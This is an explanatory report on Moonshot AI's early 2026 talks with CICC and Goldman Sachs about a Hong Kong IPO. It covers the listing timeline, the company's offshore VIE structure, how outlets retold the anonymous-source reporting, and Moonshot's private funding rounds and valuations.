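# Moonshot AI's early talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs about a Hong Kong IPO, March 2026

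## Moonshot AI and how a Chinese company lists in Hong Kong

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and the large language models behind it. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked on AI projects at Google and Meta, founded it in 2023 with two partners. The company sells tiered subscriptions to the chatbot and charges businesses for the use of its models. The Edge Singapore's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*, a Bloomberg story of 14 March 2026, put it behind two Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, in commercialisation. Its latest model at that point was K2.5, which came out in January, handles text, images and video in a single prompt, and runs Moonshot's version of the AI agent OpenClaw. (K2.5 did not stay the latest for long. By July Gordon (2026) was writing in Fortune about K3, a model with 2.8 trillion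 parameters.)

On 26 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had held talks with China International Capital Corp (CICC) and Goldman Sachs about an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026) ran the same day. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company was in the "early stages" of considering the idea. A company listing in Hong Kong has many steps to complete between its first conversation with a bank and its first day of trading.

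### From first talks to first trade

A&O Shearman's *Indicative timeline for an IPO in Hong Kong*, a law firm's guide for other lawyers, counts backwards from the day the shares start to trade. In outline:

| Days before trading | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the count begins | The company talks to banks, chooses its sponsors and puts its corporate structure in order |
| 210 | Kick-off meeting; the sponsors' engagement letters go to the exchange; due diligence and drafting begin |
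| 120 | The last private investors have paid for their shares |
| 80 | The company applies to the exchange, and files with the mainland regulator within three working days |
| 79 to 22 | Regulators ask questions and the company answers them |
| 18 | Listing hearing |
| 14 | Marketing to large investors begins |
| 8 | The company publishes its prospectus and opens the offer to the Hong Kong public |
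| 5 | The company and the banks agree the price |
| 0 | Trading begins |

The talks that Bloomberg described belong in the top row. At that stage, a company may be talking to several banks at once. It hasn't hired any of them, they haven't vouched for anything, and either side can end the talks without telling anyone.

The first regulated step is the formal appointment of a sponsor, the bank that will vouch for the application. HKEX, which operates the Hong Kong exchange, requires at least two months between that appointment and the application, according to its *FAQ 24*. If Moonshot had appointed a sponsor on the day of the Bloomberg story, it could not have applied before late May, and by A&O Shearman's timeline it would have begun trading around 22 October. That timeline assumes that the company has already finished any reorganisation and gives the regulators satisfactory answers in reasonable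 time.

During due diligence, the sponsor and the lawyers check the business. Accountants meanwhile prepare a report on the last three financial years, which covers roughly the whole history of a company founded in 2023 and listing in 2026. Every statement in the prospectus needs support, from independent documents where possible, because directors and sponsors can be liable for false statements.

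Private fundraising can delay a listing. Unless the money from pre-IPO investors arrived at least 28 clear days before the application, the exchange will not allow the listing until 120 clear days after the last such investment is complete. Moonshot was raising as much as $1 billion in March 2026, and further rounds could push back its earliest possible listing date.

A company submits a nearly complete draft of its prospectus with its application. A version without the details of the offer usually appears on the exchange's website about a day later, which is how outsiders learn for certain that the company has applied. In a confidential filing, however, the draft stays private until after the hearing. In March 2026 only a minority of applicants qualified to file this way, and the exchange had just proposed opening the option to every new applicant, as KPMG's *HKEX’s consultation on proposals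 to enhance listing competitiveness* (2026) explains. The absence of a draft on the website is therefore weak evidence that a company has not applied.

The company must also file with the mainland regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. The CSRC then officially has 20 working days to finish, but A&O Shearman warns that the timing is hard to predict, especially for companies that control their Chinese business by contract, because the CSRC consults other departments about them. The company has to show the exchange that the CSRC has finished before the hearing can go ahead, so the filing affects the timetable much as a permission would.

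At the hearing, the exchange's Listing Committee decides whether the company is suitable to list. If it approves, managers pitch the shares to funds on a roadshow. Meanwhile, the banks collect orders to find out how much investors would buy and at what price. This process, called book building, determines the final price.

The final stage of a Hong Kong listing is quick. MiniMax, which listed there in January 2026, opened its public offer on 31 December 2025 and closed it at noon on 6 January. The price was to be set by the next day, and trading was scheduled to start on 9 January. MiniMax offered about 25.4 million shares at no more than HK$165 each, or HK$4.2 billion at most before any extra shares. About 5% of the shares were initially set aside for the Hong Kong public and the rest for international investors. Based on the proportions in its notice, the offer covered only about 8% of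 the company.

Most existing shareholders sell nothing on the day of the listing, and early investors typically wait some months before they can sell. The banks usually ask major shareholders and directors to agree not to sell for a lock-up period, typically 180 days. Under a separate exchange rule, a shareholder with more than 30% can't sell any shares for the first six months, and can't sell enough to lose control in the six months after that.

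### What the banks do

CICC and Goldman could have been discussing either of two jobs, or both. One is the job of sponsor, which works for the company but owes duties to the regulators. The law firm Charltons summarises these duties under the code of conduct of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission. A sponsor must carry out all reasonable due diligence before the company applies to list, and must assure the regulators that the listing document tells investors enough to form a justified opinion. If the prospectus is misleading, the sponsor can be held liable along with the directors.

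An underwriter finds buyers for the shares, runs the order book and promises to buy any that are left unsold. Hong Kong requires the offer to be fully underwritten, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Gateway to Hong Kong Listings* (2026).

The same bank often does both jobs, and the code requires at least one of the banks leading the sale, or an affiliate, to act as a sponsor too. CICC recently worked on the listing of MiniMax, a Moonshot rival, as stabilising manager, the bank that may buy shares for a few weeks after a listing to support the price. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot had talked to CICC and Goldman Sachs about "working on an offering", but not which roles they would take.

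### Whose shares does the public buy?

The top row of the timetable also includes organising the corporate structure, which can be the hardest part for a Chinese AI company. Many such companies have two layers. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of ownership at five Chinese AI developers, describes a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, in which venture investors hold shares, and beneath it a mainland operating company with the staff, licences and revenue. The legal form of a listing determines which company sells shares to the public and how the two are connected.

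| Form | Ownership chain | Where a dollar investor's shares sit |
|---|---|---|
| Red chip held through shares | Investor → Cayman company → Hong Kong company → mainland operating company | In the Cayman company, which owns the business through subsidiaries |
| Red chip with a VIE | Investor → Cayman company → Hong Kong company → mainland subsidiary ⇢ contracts ⇢ operating company | In the Cayman company, which controls the business but does not own it |
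| H share | Investor → mainland company | In the mainland company itself |

A red chip is a company incorporated outside mainland China whose business and assets are mainly inside it. *Understanding red-chip structures in Cayman Islands*, by Huang, Xu and Yu of the offshore law firm Harneys, reports that 1,026 of the 1,319 mainland enterprises listed in Hong Kong at the end of 2020 had used this route. It lists Cayman's attractions, which include English-style common law, no tax on corporate income or capital gains, and a shareholder register closed to the public. In the simpler version of the structure, each company in the chain owns shares in the next.

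A VIE, or variable interest entity, breaks the chain at the last link. Chinese law restricts or forbids foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of telecommunications, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright gives this as the main reason the arrangement exists. Chinese citizens, typically the founder and a few others, stay on the register as owners of the operating company. They then sign contracts with a mainland subsidiary of the Cayman company. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, names four:

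- a services agreement, through which the operating company's profits leave as fees;
- a pledge of the registered owners' shares;
- a proxy over their votes;
- an option to buy the shares from them.

The Cayman company can then include the business in its accounts as if it owned it. But its shareholders rely on the registered owners to honor the contracts and on Chinese courts and regulators not to invalidate them.

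A company can switch from a VIE to direct ownership before it lists, as MiniMax did. MiniMax used a VIE because its apps needed an internet licence in a field where foreigners may own no more than half of a company. It moved two web domains and some software to companies that its founder controls, which could hold the licences instead, and then ended the VIE contracts in June 2025. It later listed as a Cayman company that owned its main subsidiaries outright.

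Moonshot had a VIE in the spring of 2026. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) reported in April that Yang held 78.968% of the mainland company, while Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and the venture firm HongShan had invested offshore, as part of a total of about $2.2 billion. Yang's percentage doesn't measure his share of Moonshot's value, because the mainland register in a VIE shows only the operating company's registered shareholders, and the contracts can send the economic benefit elsewhere.

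Moonshot told shareholders in May that it would change its corporate structure. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) called the existing arrangement a "red-chip structure", while TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* called it a VIE. Both terms are correct because a VIE is one kind of red-chip structure.

In an H-share listing, the company whose shares trade in Hong Kong is itself a mainland company, as Zhipu is, rather than an offshore holding company. A lawyer in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* said that a foreign fund selling out of an H-share company may trigger China's foreign-exchange rules. A sale of Cayman shares happens outside China, where Chinese officials see much less of it.

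An offshore company must still file with the CSRC. The filing rules go by substance over form, as the law firm Seyfarth puts it, so they cover a Cayman company with its main operations in China as well as a mainland one. The choice between H shares and a red-chip structure does affect how easily the filing goes through, and companies had been moving towards H shares well before Moonshot's talks became public. Figures that ION Analytics took from the law firm Han Kun, based on CSRC data, show 38 H-share and 31 red-chip listings in Hong Kong for 2024, then 102 and 29 for 2025.

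### Before the money and after it

The March reports included a valuation of Moonshot, which in a funding round can be either pre-money or post-money. The pre-money valuation is what the investors agree the company is worth before their cash arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. The new investors' stake is their money divided by the post-money valuation.

Bloomberg reported in mid-March that Moonshot wanted to raise as much as $1 billion at a valuation of "about US$18 billion", but did not specify whether that included the new money. If it did, the existing shares were worth $17 billion and the new investors would get 1/18 of the company, about 5.6%. If it did not, the company would be worth $19 billion after the round and the new investors would get 1/19, about 5.3%. An existing shareholder with 10% would end up with 9.4% in the first case and 9.5% in the second.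 The difference is small because the round was small relative to the company, and it would be smaller still if Moonshot raised less than $1 billion, but the $18 billion figure is too ambiguous for precise calculations. For a later round, Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) gave a value of $20 billion "after the investment".

Both kinds of figure differ somewhat from a listed company's market value because they come from a price that a few investors negotiated for new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. New shares often carry rights that older ones lack, such as a right to make the company buy them back. The Hong Kong exchange requires a company to end such buy-back rights before it applies to list, and to remove or alter other special rights before trading starts. A private investor in Moonshot at $18 billion could therefore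 have been paying partly for protections that a buyer of Zhipu or MiniMax shares on the exchange would not have.

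## What the press reported in March 2026

Almost everything the public learned in March 2026 about a Moonshot listing came from two news stories, both based on anonymous sources. Bloomberg published one on 26 March, and the Wall Street Journal had published the other by 30 March. TNW noted in May that Bloomberg was the first to report the idea of a Hong Kong IPO.

### The Bloomberg story

The text that China Daily ran that afternoon opens by describing Moonshot as being in the "early stages" of considering an IPO in Hong Kong. A company can consider a listing for years, and readers could not tell from the text whether Yang wanted one or whether Moonshot's directors had ever discussed it.

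The sources said Moonshot hoped to benefit from investors' growing fascination with AI. Bloomberg pointed to two rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares had soared since they listed in Hong Kong in January. A boom in AI shares is a good reason to sell shares soon, but a weaker reason to sell them in Hong Kong in particular. It must count for something that investors there had just put a high price on two similar companies, but nobody in the China Daily text makes that argument or mentions Shanghai or New York.

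The claim that Moonshot had "held talks" with CICC and Goldman Sachs about "working on an offering" is firmer, because it concerns whether specific conversations took place. It is supported by the later Reuters story in DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which reported that both banks were working on the IPO by September. But "talks" could mean anything from a first pitch meeting to negotiating fees, and either side could have initiated them. Banks court promising companies long before those companies ask for help, so Moonshot may not have approached either bank.

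Bloomberg cautioned that the timing was uncertain and that the deliberations might not result in an IPO. These caveats were accurate as far as anyone can tell, but readers can't infer much about Moonshot from them, including whether it had doubts, because Bloomberg attaches similar ones to other stories of this kind. For example, Bloomberg's *Baidu Is Said to Weigh Hong Kong IPO for AI Chip Unit* (2025) described the deliberations over Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip business, as at an early stage, with timing and size uncertain.

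Moonshot and Goldman declined to comment, and CICC did not respond. Banks seldom discuss clients or possible clients, so Goldman's refusal and CICC's silence carry almost no information. Moonshot's refusal is a little more informative, because the company could have denied the story.

Bloomberg's sources left a good deal out:

- how much money Moonshot would raise, and how many shares it would sell;
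- the price of the shares, or the value of the whole company at the listing (the $18 billion in the story belongs to the private funding round);
- a date for the application or for the start of trading;
- any formal appointment of a bank, as sponsor or as underwriter;
- anything that Moonshot's investors had done for the plan, or thought of it.

The missing size may mean that Moonshot and the banks had not settled on an amount by 26 March, or that the people talking to Bloomberg didn't know it. Reporters print an IPO's size when they can get it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (July 2025) gave a figure of about $300 million.

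The March story reports no role for Moonshot's investors in the IPO talks. It names Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital only in a background sentence near the end, which lists them among the company's backers. It does not mention the delivery company Meituan or the social media company Xiaohongshu, although Caixin counts both among the investors. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), a May story that relayed Bloomberg's reporting on the restructuring, does not name those two among the backers either.

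Bloomberg wrote in March that Moonshot's backers "include" Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital. That wording doesn't imply a full list, so leaving out Meituan and Xiaohongshu doesn't show that they had sold their shares or had no say. Bloomberg's Zhipu story has a similar sentence, which also names Alibaba and Tencent. The Moonshot sentence identifies well-known shareholders. It is not evidence that any of the three proposed the IPO, chose Hong Kong, introduced the banks or even knew about the talks. Large shareholders in startups often hear of such plans early, and some have a contractual right to, but Bloomberg did not report either about Moonshot's shareholders.

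### What the China Daily version lacked

Bloomberg's fuller text had two passages that are missing from China Daily, one on Chinese regulators' scrutiny of red-chip companies and one on Beijing's support for domestic AI firms. The financial news site Wallstreetcn also covered this support in *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026). It reported that Beijing has consistently promised to support leading domestic companies in AI and robotics, and that the companies covered by this policy include Moonshot, DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree.

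Political support for AI companies suggests that officials would like a Moonshot listing to succeed, but scrutiny of red chips suggests that the same officials might hold it up, since Moonshot had a VIE. The reported scrutiny is more useful for judging the plan, because general support for an industry doesn't get a particular company through a CSRC filing. Doubts about offshore structures applied directly to Moonshot, which told its shareholders less than two months later that it would change its own.

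China Daily reported that the market was hot, that Moonshot had talked to two banks and that the timing was unknown. It did not suggest that the company's legal form might determine the timing.

It seems unlikely that China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, cut the passage on regulators for political reasons, because the passage that flattered Beijing is missing too. The newspaper may have cut the story for length, as editors routinely do with agency copy, or used an early version, since Bloomberg often adds to a story after first publishing it.

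### How the claim hardened

Other outlets began retelling the Bloomberg story within hours, some with more certainty than Bloomberg had. They included Wallstreetcn, the crypto news site BroadChain (*Kimi's parent company Moonshot AI considers Hong Kong IPO*, 2026) and, four days later, the business site KrASIA (*Moonshot AI in early IPO talks*). Their wording compares as follows.

| Outlet | Date | The plan | The banks | Caveats on timing and outcome |
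|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Daily | 26 March | "early stages of considering" | "held talks" | Both present |
| Wallstreetcn | 26 March | "early stages of considering" | "contacted and negotiated" | Both present |
| BroadChain | 26 March | "considering" | "has engaged" in the headline, "initiated discussions" in the summary | Both absent |
| KrASIA | 30 March | "considering", at "an early stage" | "held talks" | Both present |

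The worst error is BroadChain's "has engaged", which in finance means that a company has hired a bank, not just talked to it. BroadChain's English text is a machine translation, which probably explains the error. The Chinese headline uses *jieqia*, a verb for contacting someone about a piece of business, which is close to what Bloomberg reported.

Wallstreetcn kept all of Bloomberg's caveats but added, in a second passage about the banks, that Moonshot was in contact with them about "underwriting matters". Bloomberg had not specified whether the banks might be underwriters, sponsors or both. Wallstreetcn may have been using "underwriting" loosely for everything a bank does in an IPO. Either way, the word isn't evidence of which role the banks wanted.

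Later coverage also made a possible IPO sound scheduled. By June, *China AI Startup Moonshot AI to Raise $2 Billion* (2026), from the wealth-management site Caproasia, was calling the money Moonshot was then raising a "pre-IPO" round and saying the company had been "planning" a Hong Kong IPO in March. A round is only "pre-IPO" if an IPO follows, and nobody could promise investors that in March.

KrASIA kept all the caveats in two sentences, so brevity doesn't excuse leaving them out. All of these articles repeat what Bloomberg reported from its sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

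By 21 April, Moonshot had warned the public about fake advertisements for pre-IPO investments, according to Caixin. There is no sign that the March coverage inspired them, but talk of a coming IPO can help fraudsters, who need people to believe that the company will list.

### The Wall Street Journal on the Cayman company

The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Moonshot might replace its Cayman holding company with a mainland or Hong Kong one to prepare for a Hong Kong IPO, and that it planned to raise money at a valuation of about $18 billion. The AI newsletter Ben's Bites had the story's headline and summary on its news page, in *Moonshot AI may scrap its Cayman structure*, by 30 March. If TNW is right that Bloomberg was first to report the IPO, the Journal's story came out between 26 and 30 March.

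This account goes further than Bloomberg's because it describes work beyond talking to bankers. Those talks take only time, but replacing the company whose shares all the investors own is a major undertaking, and a management that is seriously weighing it probably has more than an idle interest in a listing. Still, the summary says only "may", and nothing in it suggests that Moonshot had decided. Nearly four weeks later, Caixin reported that Moonshot was still weighing whether to keep the structure or dismantle it.

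The two alternatives that the Journal's sources mentioned differ more than they seem to. If a mainland company became the parent, Moonshot would list H shares, as Zhipu did. Moving the parent from the Cayman Islands to Hong Kong would leave Moonshot a red chip, the category of company that regulators were scrutinising, because Hong Kong counts as outside mainland China for this purpose. Foreign investors might have accepted a Hong Kong parent more easily, but it is harder to see how it would have satisfied a regulator that objected to offshore parents in general. The sources' mention of both options suggests that Moonshot had not yet worked out what the regulators wanted, or perhaps that the regulators hadn't made it clear.

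The Journal's story, unlike Bloomberg's, also implies a role for the investors. If Moonshot removed its Cayman company, the offshore stakes of Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaohongshu would have to be moved. According to Caixin, Moonshot would have to renegotiate investors' exit terms, their rights to make the company buy back their shares, and options. The structure would therefore have given the investors bargaining power over a restructuring, whatever they thought of the IPO itself. Neither Bloomberg nor the Journal's summary mentions any investor using that power in March.

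A restructuring would also have determined the IPO's timing. Caixin reported that a full unwinding takes six to twelve months, plus time for regulatory reviews. Had Moonshot started at the end of March, it would have finished between the end of September 2026 and the end of March 2027. If the application had to wait for the new structure, A&O Shearman's figure of 80 days from application to trading would put the first trade in the second half of December 2026 at the earliest, or in the second half of June 2027 if the unwinding took twelve months. This was probably a large part of why Bloomberg's sources called the timing uncertain.

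The Journal's story partly confirms Bloomberg's. The detail about the Cayman company is new, so the Journal's reporters had done some reporting of their own. But the $18 billion figure matches what Bloomberg had already published, and only a small circle of people would have known about a possible IPO, so some of them may have talked to both outlets. The Journal did prove right about the restructuring. It reported on 13 November that Moonshot was deactivating the Cayman company, according to *Moonshot AI*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

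### Why these two banks?

CICC is an investment bank based in Beijing, and its largest shareholder belongs to China's sovereign wealth fund. Goldman Sachs is based in New York. Neither Moonshot nor the banks have explained the choice of banks, and Bloomberg's sources gave no reason for it.

CICC's obvious qualification in March 2026 was its recent work on MiniMax's listing. As stabilising manager, it would have had a close view of demand for a Chinese AI company's shares. A founder planning a similar listing might want to hear what CICC had learned, but might also hesitate to share his plans with a bank that had so recently helped a competitor. CICC would also have been a more natural choice than Goldman Sachs to deal with the CSRC and Chinese funds, though this is a guess based on what kind of bank it is.

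The Hong Kong public gets only a small part of an offer like MiniMax's, so who buys the shares, and at what price, depends heavily on the bank's large clients. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, wrote that a mainland listing reaches domestic capital, while Hong Kong offers an international investor base. A company that chose Hong Kong partly for its foreign investors would want a bank, such as Goldman, that those investors already deal with. On this reading, Moonshot chose both the banks and Hong Kong because it wanted to sell to Chinese and foreign funds in one offering.

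The banks that joined later fit that reading. According to TNW's *Export controls went after China’s chips*, Deutsche Bank and then Bank of America had joined CICC and Goldman by September. Three of the four banks are Western, which suggests Moonshot expected to need many foreign buyers, although banks also win places in an IPO for other reasons, such as a long relationship with the company or one of its shareholders.

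CICC and Goldman may simply be the two banks that Bloomberg's sources knew about. "Held talks with" doesn't exclude other banks, and Moonshot could have been hearing pitches from half a dozen. In that case, the pairing of one Chinese and one American bank would reflect who was talking to reporters more than Moonshot's strategy.

In July, almost four months after the Bloomberg story, TNW's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* still described the two banks as "in talks to work on the offering". Moonshot may have been slow to sign, or TNW may have repeated the March wording without checking whether it still held. Either way, the July coverage does not support the idea that Moonshot had hired anyone in March.

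### How far to trust unnamed people

The outcomes of similar stories can help in judging this one. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Alibaba-Backed ‘AI Dragon’ MiniMax Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that MiniMax was considering a Hong Kong IPO, possibly that year. MiniMax's trading was scheduled to start on 9 January 2026, nine days after the year ended. In July 2025, Bloomberg's sources said that Zhipu was thinking of moving its IPO from the mainland to Hong Kong, which was the main news in that story, and Zhipu also listed there in January.

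MiniMax and Zhipu were further along than Moonshot when Bloomberg wrote about them. MiniMax "has hired financial advisers", Bloomberg's sources said, and Zhipu was "working with" advisers, while Moonshot had only talked to banks. MiniMax's first trade was scheduled for 204 days after Bloomberg's story, close to the 210 days that A&O Shearman allows from the kick-off meeting. Moonshot was still restructuring 232 days after the story about its talks. The March wording separated talking to banks from hiring them, and retellings that described Moonshot's talks as an engagement lost that useful distinction.

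Two successes are too few to establish a reliable success rate. People remember the Zhipu and MiniMax stories because the companies went on to list. When talks don't lead to a listing, often no one writes a follow-up, and the original report is forgotten instead of being counted as a miss.

Bloomberg said its sources were anonymous because the information was private, but it did not give their jobs. They could have been Moonshot staff, bankers, lawyers or people at an investor, and several of these would have had something to gain. Moonshot was trying to raise up to $1 billion at the time, and private investors pay more readily when they can see a way to sell later. A bank might like the market to know that it was being considered. Such reports can also move share prices immediately. Baidu's shares rose as much as 7.8% in Hong Kong on the day of the Kunlunxin report. None of this means that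 anyone misled Bloomberg, but a source with an interest can be accurate about whether a meeting took place and still describe its purpose too favorably.

The March stories relied on several people with knowledge of the matter, who spoke to an experienced newsroom. Their accounts are good evidence that Moonshot had spoken to CICC and Goldman, but much weaker evidence of Moonshot's motives. They could not have established what Moonshot would do next because, the sources said, it hadn't decided.

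The company's own statements don't always settle things either. In August, Moonshot denied a rumour that it would file for its IPO that month. A few days into September, the press reported that it had filed confidentially, and this time Moonshot said it had no comment and no information to disclose, according to the news site TechNode. The August denial may have been entirely correct, but it covered only that month and did not rule out a filing a week or so later.

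## What Moonshot had said about listing and how much it had raised

In an internal letter dated 31 December 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang, told staff that the company had more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", though he did not rule one out. Bloomberg reported the talks with CICC and Goldman twelve weeks later.

### The letter and its reasons

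The Chinese technology outlet LatePost first reported on the letter, on the same day. The South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* brought the news to English-language readers, relying on LatePost. (Alibaba, a Moonshot shareholder, owns the newspaper.) SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI, one of China’s leading ‘AI Tigers,’ raises $500M* (2026) wrongly said that the newspaper had seen the letter itself, which would make it a second independent source. Moonshot declined to comment, but the letter is probably genuine, since Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation* cited it in February without crediting another outlet.

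GMT8Press' *Kimi's valuation has risen to 18 billion US dollars* (2026) quotes Yang as writing that Moonshot's funding exceeded what most IPOs raise, and that it could raise more from the "primary market", meaning private investors. His comparison may hold for most IPOs, but the $500 million Moonshot had just raised was less than the target of either IPO his staff were probably watching. MiniMax planned to raise $538 million in Hong Kong, and Zhipu slightly more.

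The other reason was how much cash Moonshot already had. ChainCatcher's *The Dark Side of the Moon completes $500 million Series C financing* (2025), whose title translates Moonshot's Chinese name, compared that amount with what Zhipu and MiniMax would have after listing. Zhipu had 2.55 billion yuan in June 2025 and expected about 3.8 billion from its IPO, for a total of about 6.35 billion. MiniMax had 7.35 billion in September and expected 3.4 to 3.8 billion, for a total of about 11 billion. So Moonshot already had roughly as much as MiniMax would have after going public, and far more than Zhipu would. This argument seems to have come from people near the company rather than from Yang. ChainCatcher cites unnamed sources for the conclusion that Moonshot could afford to wait, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* cites an insider.

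Yang planned to spend the new money on AI chips and training the K3 model, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). The headline is a little stronger than the letter, which expressed no hurry to go public.

Moonshot had said something similar in November, while it was still negotiating the round. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI nears new funding* reported that the company denied giving investors any IPO timeline. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI in Talks for New Funding Round* mentioned market talk of a listing in 2026 and the company's denial that it had set a timetable. Neither denial ruled out a listing, and the talk shows that people in the market already expected one before Moonshot's rivals had gone public.

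### The private rounds

Moonshot opened to outside investors in May 2023, when it had 20 employees and no language model. ION Analytics' *Deal focus* describes an angel round, the earliest kind of outside investment, about a month later. In October, Long-Z, the venture arm of Meituan, led the first part of the next round. Before investing, Long-Z had suggested people for Moonshot to recruit.

Alibaba then led a far larger round, valuing the year-old company at about $2.5 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported from Bloomberg. After a smaller raise that summer, no new round appears until the end of 2025. CNBC's *Alibaba-backed startup Moonshot AI valuation up $500 million* (2026) reported the company closing another round within three weeks of Yang's letter, and CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) reported its valuation more than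 doubling by mid-February.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | No figure | No figure | No leader named; HongShan, Monolith and ZhenFund took part | ION Analytics |
| October 2023 | About $300 million | No figure | Long-Z (first part) | ION Analytics |
| February 2024 | $1 billion or more | About $2.5 billion | Alibaba | Fortune; ION Analytics; Sacra |
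| August 2024 | $300 million | About $3.3 billion | No leader named | TMTPost; Sacra |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion, post-money | IDG Capital, with $150 million | South China Morning Post; ChainCatcher |
| January to February 2026 | More than $700 million | $4.8 billion or $10 billion | Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital | CNBC; Bloomberg; CnTechPost |
| March 2026 (talks only) | Up to $1 billion | About $18 billion | No leader named | The Edge Singapore |

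Several entries are less certain than they look in a table. ION Analytics wrote that Moonshot and three rivals had each closed rounds of about $300 million in the past year, but it didn't say which of Moonshot's rounds it meant, so assigning that sum to October 2023 is a guess. The February 2024 date comes from Sacra. Fortune, writing in early March, said only "in recent months", and ION Analytics' sources said the round was still open. One Sacra text dates the $4.3 billion round to January 2025, but another correctly gives December 2025.

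The December round was also smaller than Moonshot had reportedly wanted. TMTPost's sources said in November that the company was seeking about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of roughly $4 billion. It raised $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion ($4.3 billion post-money). Yang called the round significantly oversubscribed, and it may have been, but the valuation did not exceed the one reportedly sought in November.

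Moonshot's valuation in the early 2026 round is the least certain figure. On 19 January, CNBC's two sources put it at $4.8 billion. On 17 February, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital had committed more than $700 million to a first tranche, and that Moonshot was seeking a $10 billion valuation in an expansion of the round but might not get it. A month later, Bloomberg's sources said the $700 million itself had been raised at a $10 billion valuation.

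Cheng's *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks*, a translated article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, suggests a way to reconcile these reports. A source in it says the demand at the higher valuation came from institutions that had missed the previous round. The existing backers may have invested at a valuation near $4.8 billion, and latecomers at $10 billion. (The translation says $100 billion where it means $10 billion.) If those are post-money figures, $700 million bought almost 15% of Moonshot at the lower valuation but only 7% at the higher one, which makes a big difference to any estimate of what Alibaba and Tencent own.

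The total is uncertain too. The completed rounds in the table add up to at least $2.8 billion. Caixin reported about $2.2 billion in April, which would roughly fit if it left out the early 2026 money. LatePost's count, relayed in May by CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026), is higher, at $3.9 billion over half a year. It combines three rounds totalling $1.9 billion in January and February with a new $2 billion round. The $3.9 billion total works only if the $1.9 billion includes December's $500 million. The other two rounds would then come to $1.4 billion, about twice what Bloomberg reported. The extra $700 million could belong to a further round at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion, which CnTechPost had described in February as already under way.

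The March funding talks probably never produced a separate round at an $18 billion valuation. Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* says only that Moonshot "sought" that funding before raising the $2 billion in May.

### What changed in twelve weeks

The most obvious change was the rise in the share prices of Moonshot's rivals Zhipu and MiniMax. Yang wrote his letter days before the two companies began trading, when nobody knew what public investors would pay for a Chinese AI developer. By 19 January, Zhipu was worth $13 billion and MiniMax $15.2 billion. By 17 February, they were worth about $29 billion and $34 billion, and by 26 March roughly $40 billion each.

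Moonshot's private valuation rose with its rivals' market values. It was $4.8 billion in January (37% of Zhipu's market value), $10 billion in February (34%) and $18 billion in March (45%). One of 36Kr's sources said the rivals' market values had become a "valuation anchor" for the industry. CNBC's sources had said in January that Moonshot's valuation could rise further because investors wanted stakes in Chinese AI companies that might go public.

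This weakened Yang's argument for private money. To raise $1 billion, Moonshot would have to sell about 5.3% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion, but only 2.4% at $40 billion. An IPO might not have achieved the higher price. By mid-February, Zhipu and MiniMax were trading at four to five times their IPO valuations, so most of the gain had gone to investors who bought the shares rather than to the companies. But a company that listed later could point to those prices when it set its own. Because both companies had listed in Hong Kong, their prices also gave Moonshot a reason to prefer that exchange, though none of these reports quotes the company making that argument.

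The cost of computing is a weaker explanation for the change, because it was just as much a concern in December. Yin Qi, chairman of the rival developer StepFun, told an interviewer that staying competitive in base models costs 3 to 5 billion yuan a year. At that rate, Moonshot's 10 billion yuan would last two to just over three years without revenue or the money it raised in early 2026. Moonshot seems to have spent less than that in the past. It had raised about $2.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to the table, and had $1.4 billion in the bank. If all the investment arrived as cash, it had used up only about $700 million since its founding.

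Yang's goals required more money than keeping Moonshot running. CnTechPost reported that his December memo set a goal of surpassing companies like Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Computing capacity also seems to have become scarce by spring, since LatePost reported in May that some business customers had offered guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access. Moonshot therefore had good reasons to want more money, but Yang had faced similar costs in December and concluded that private investors should cover them.

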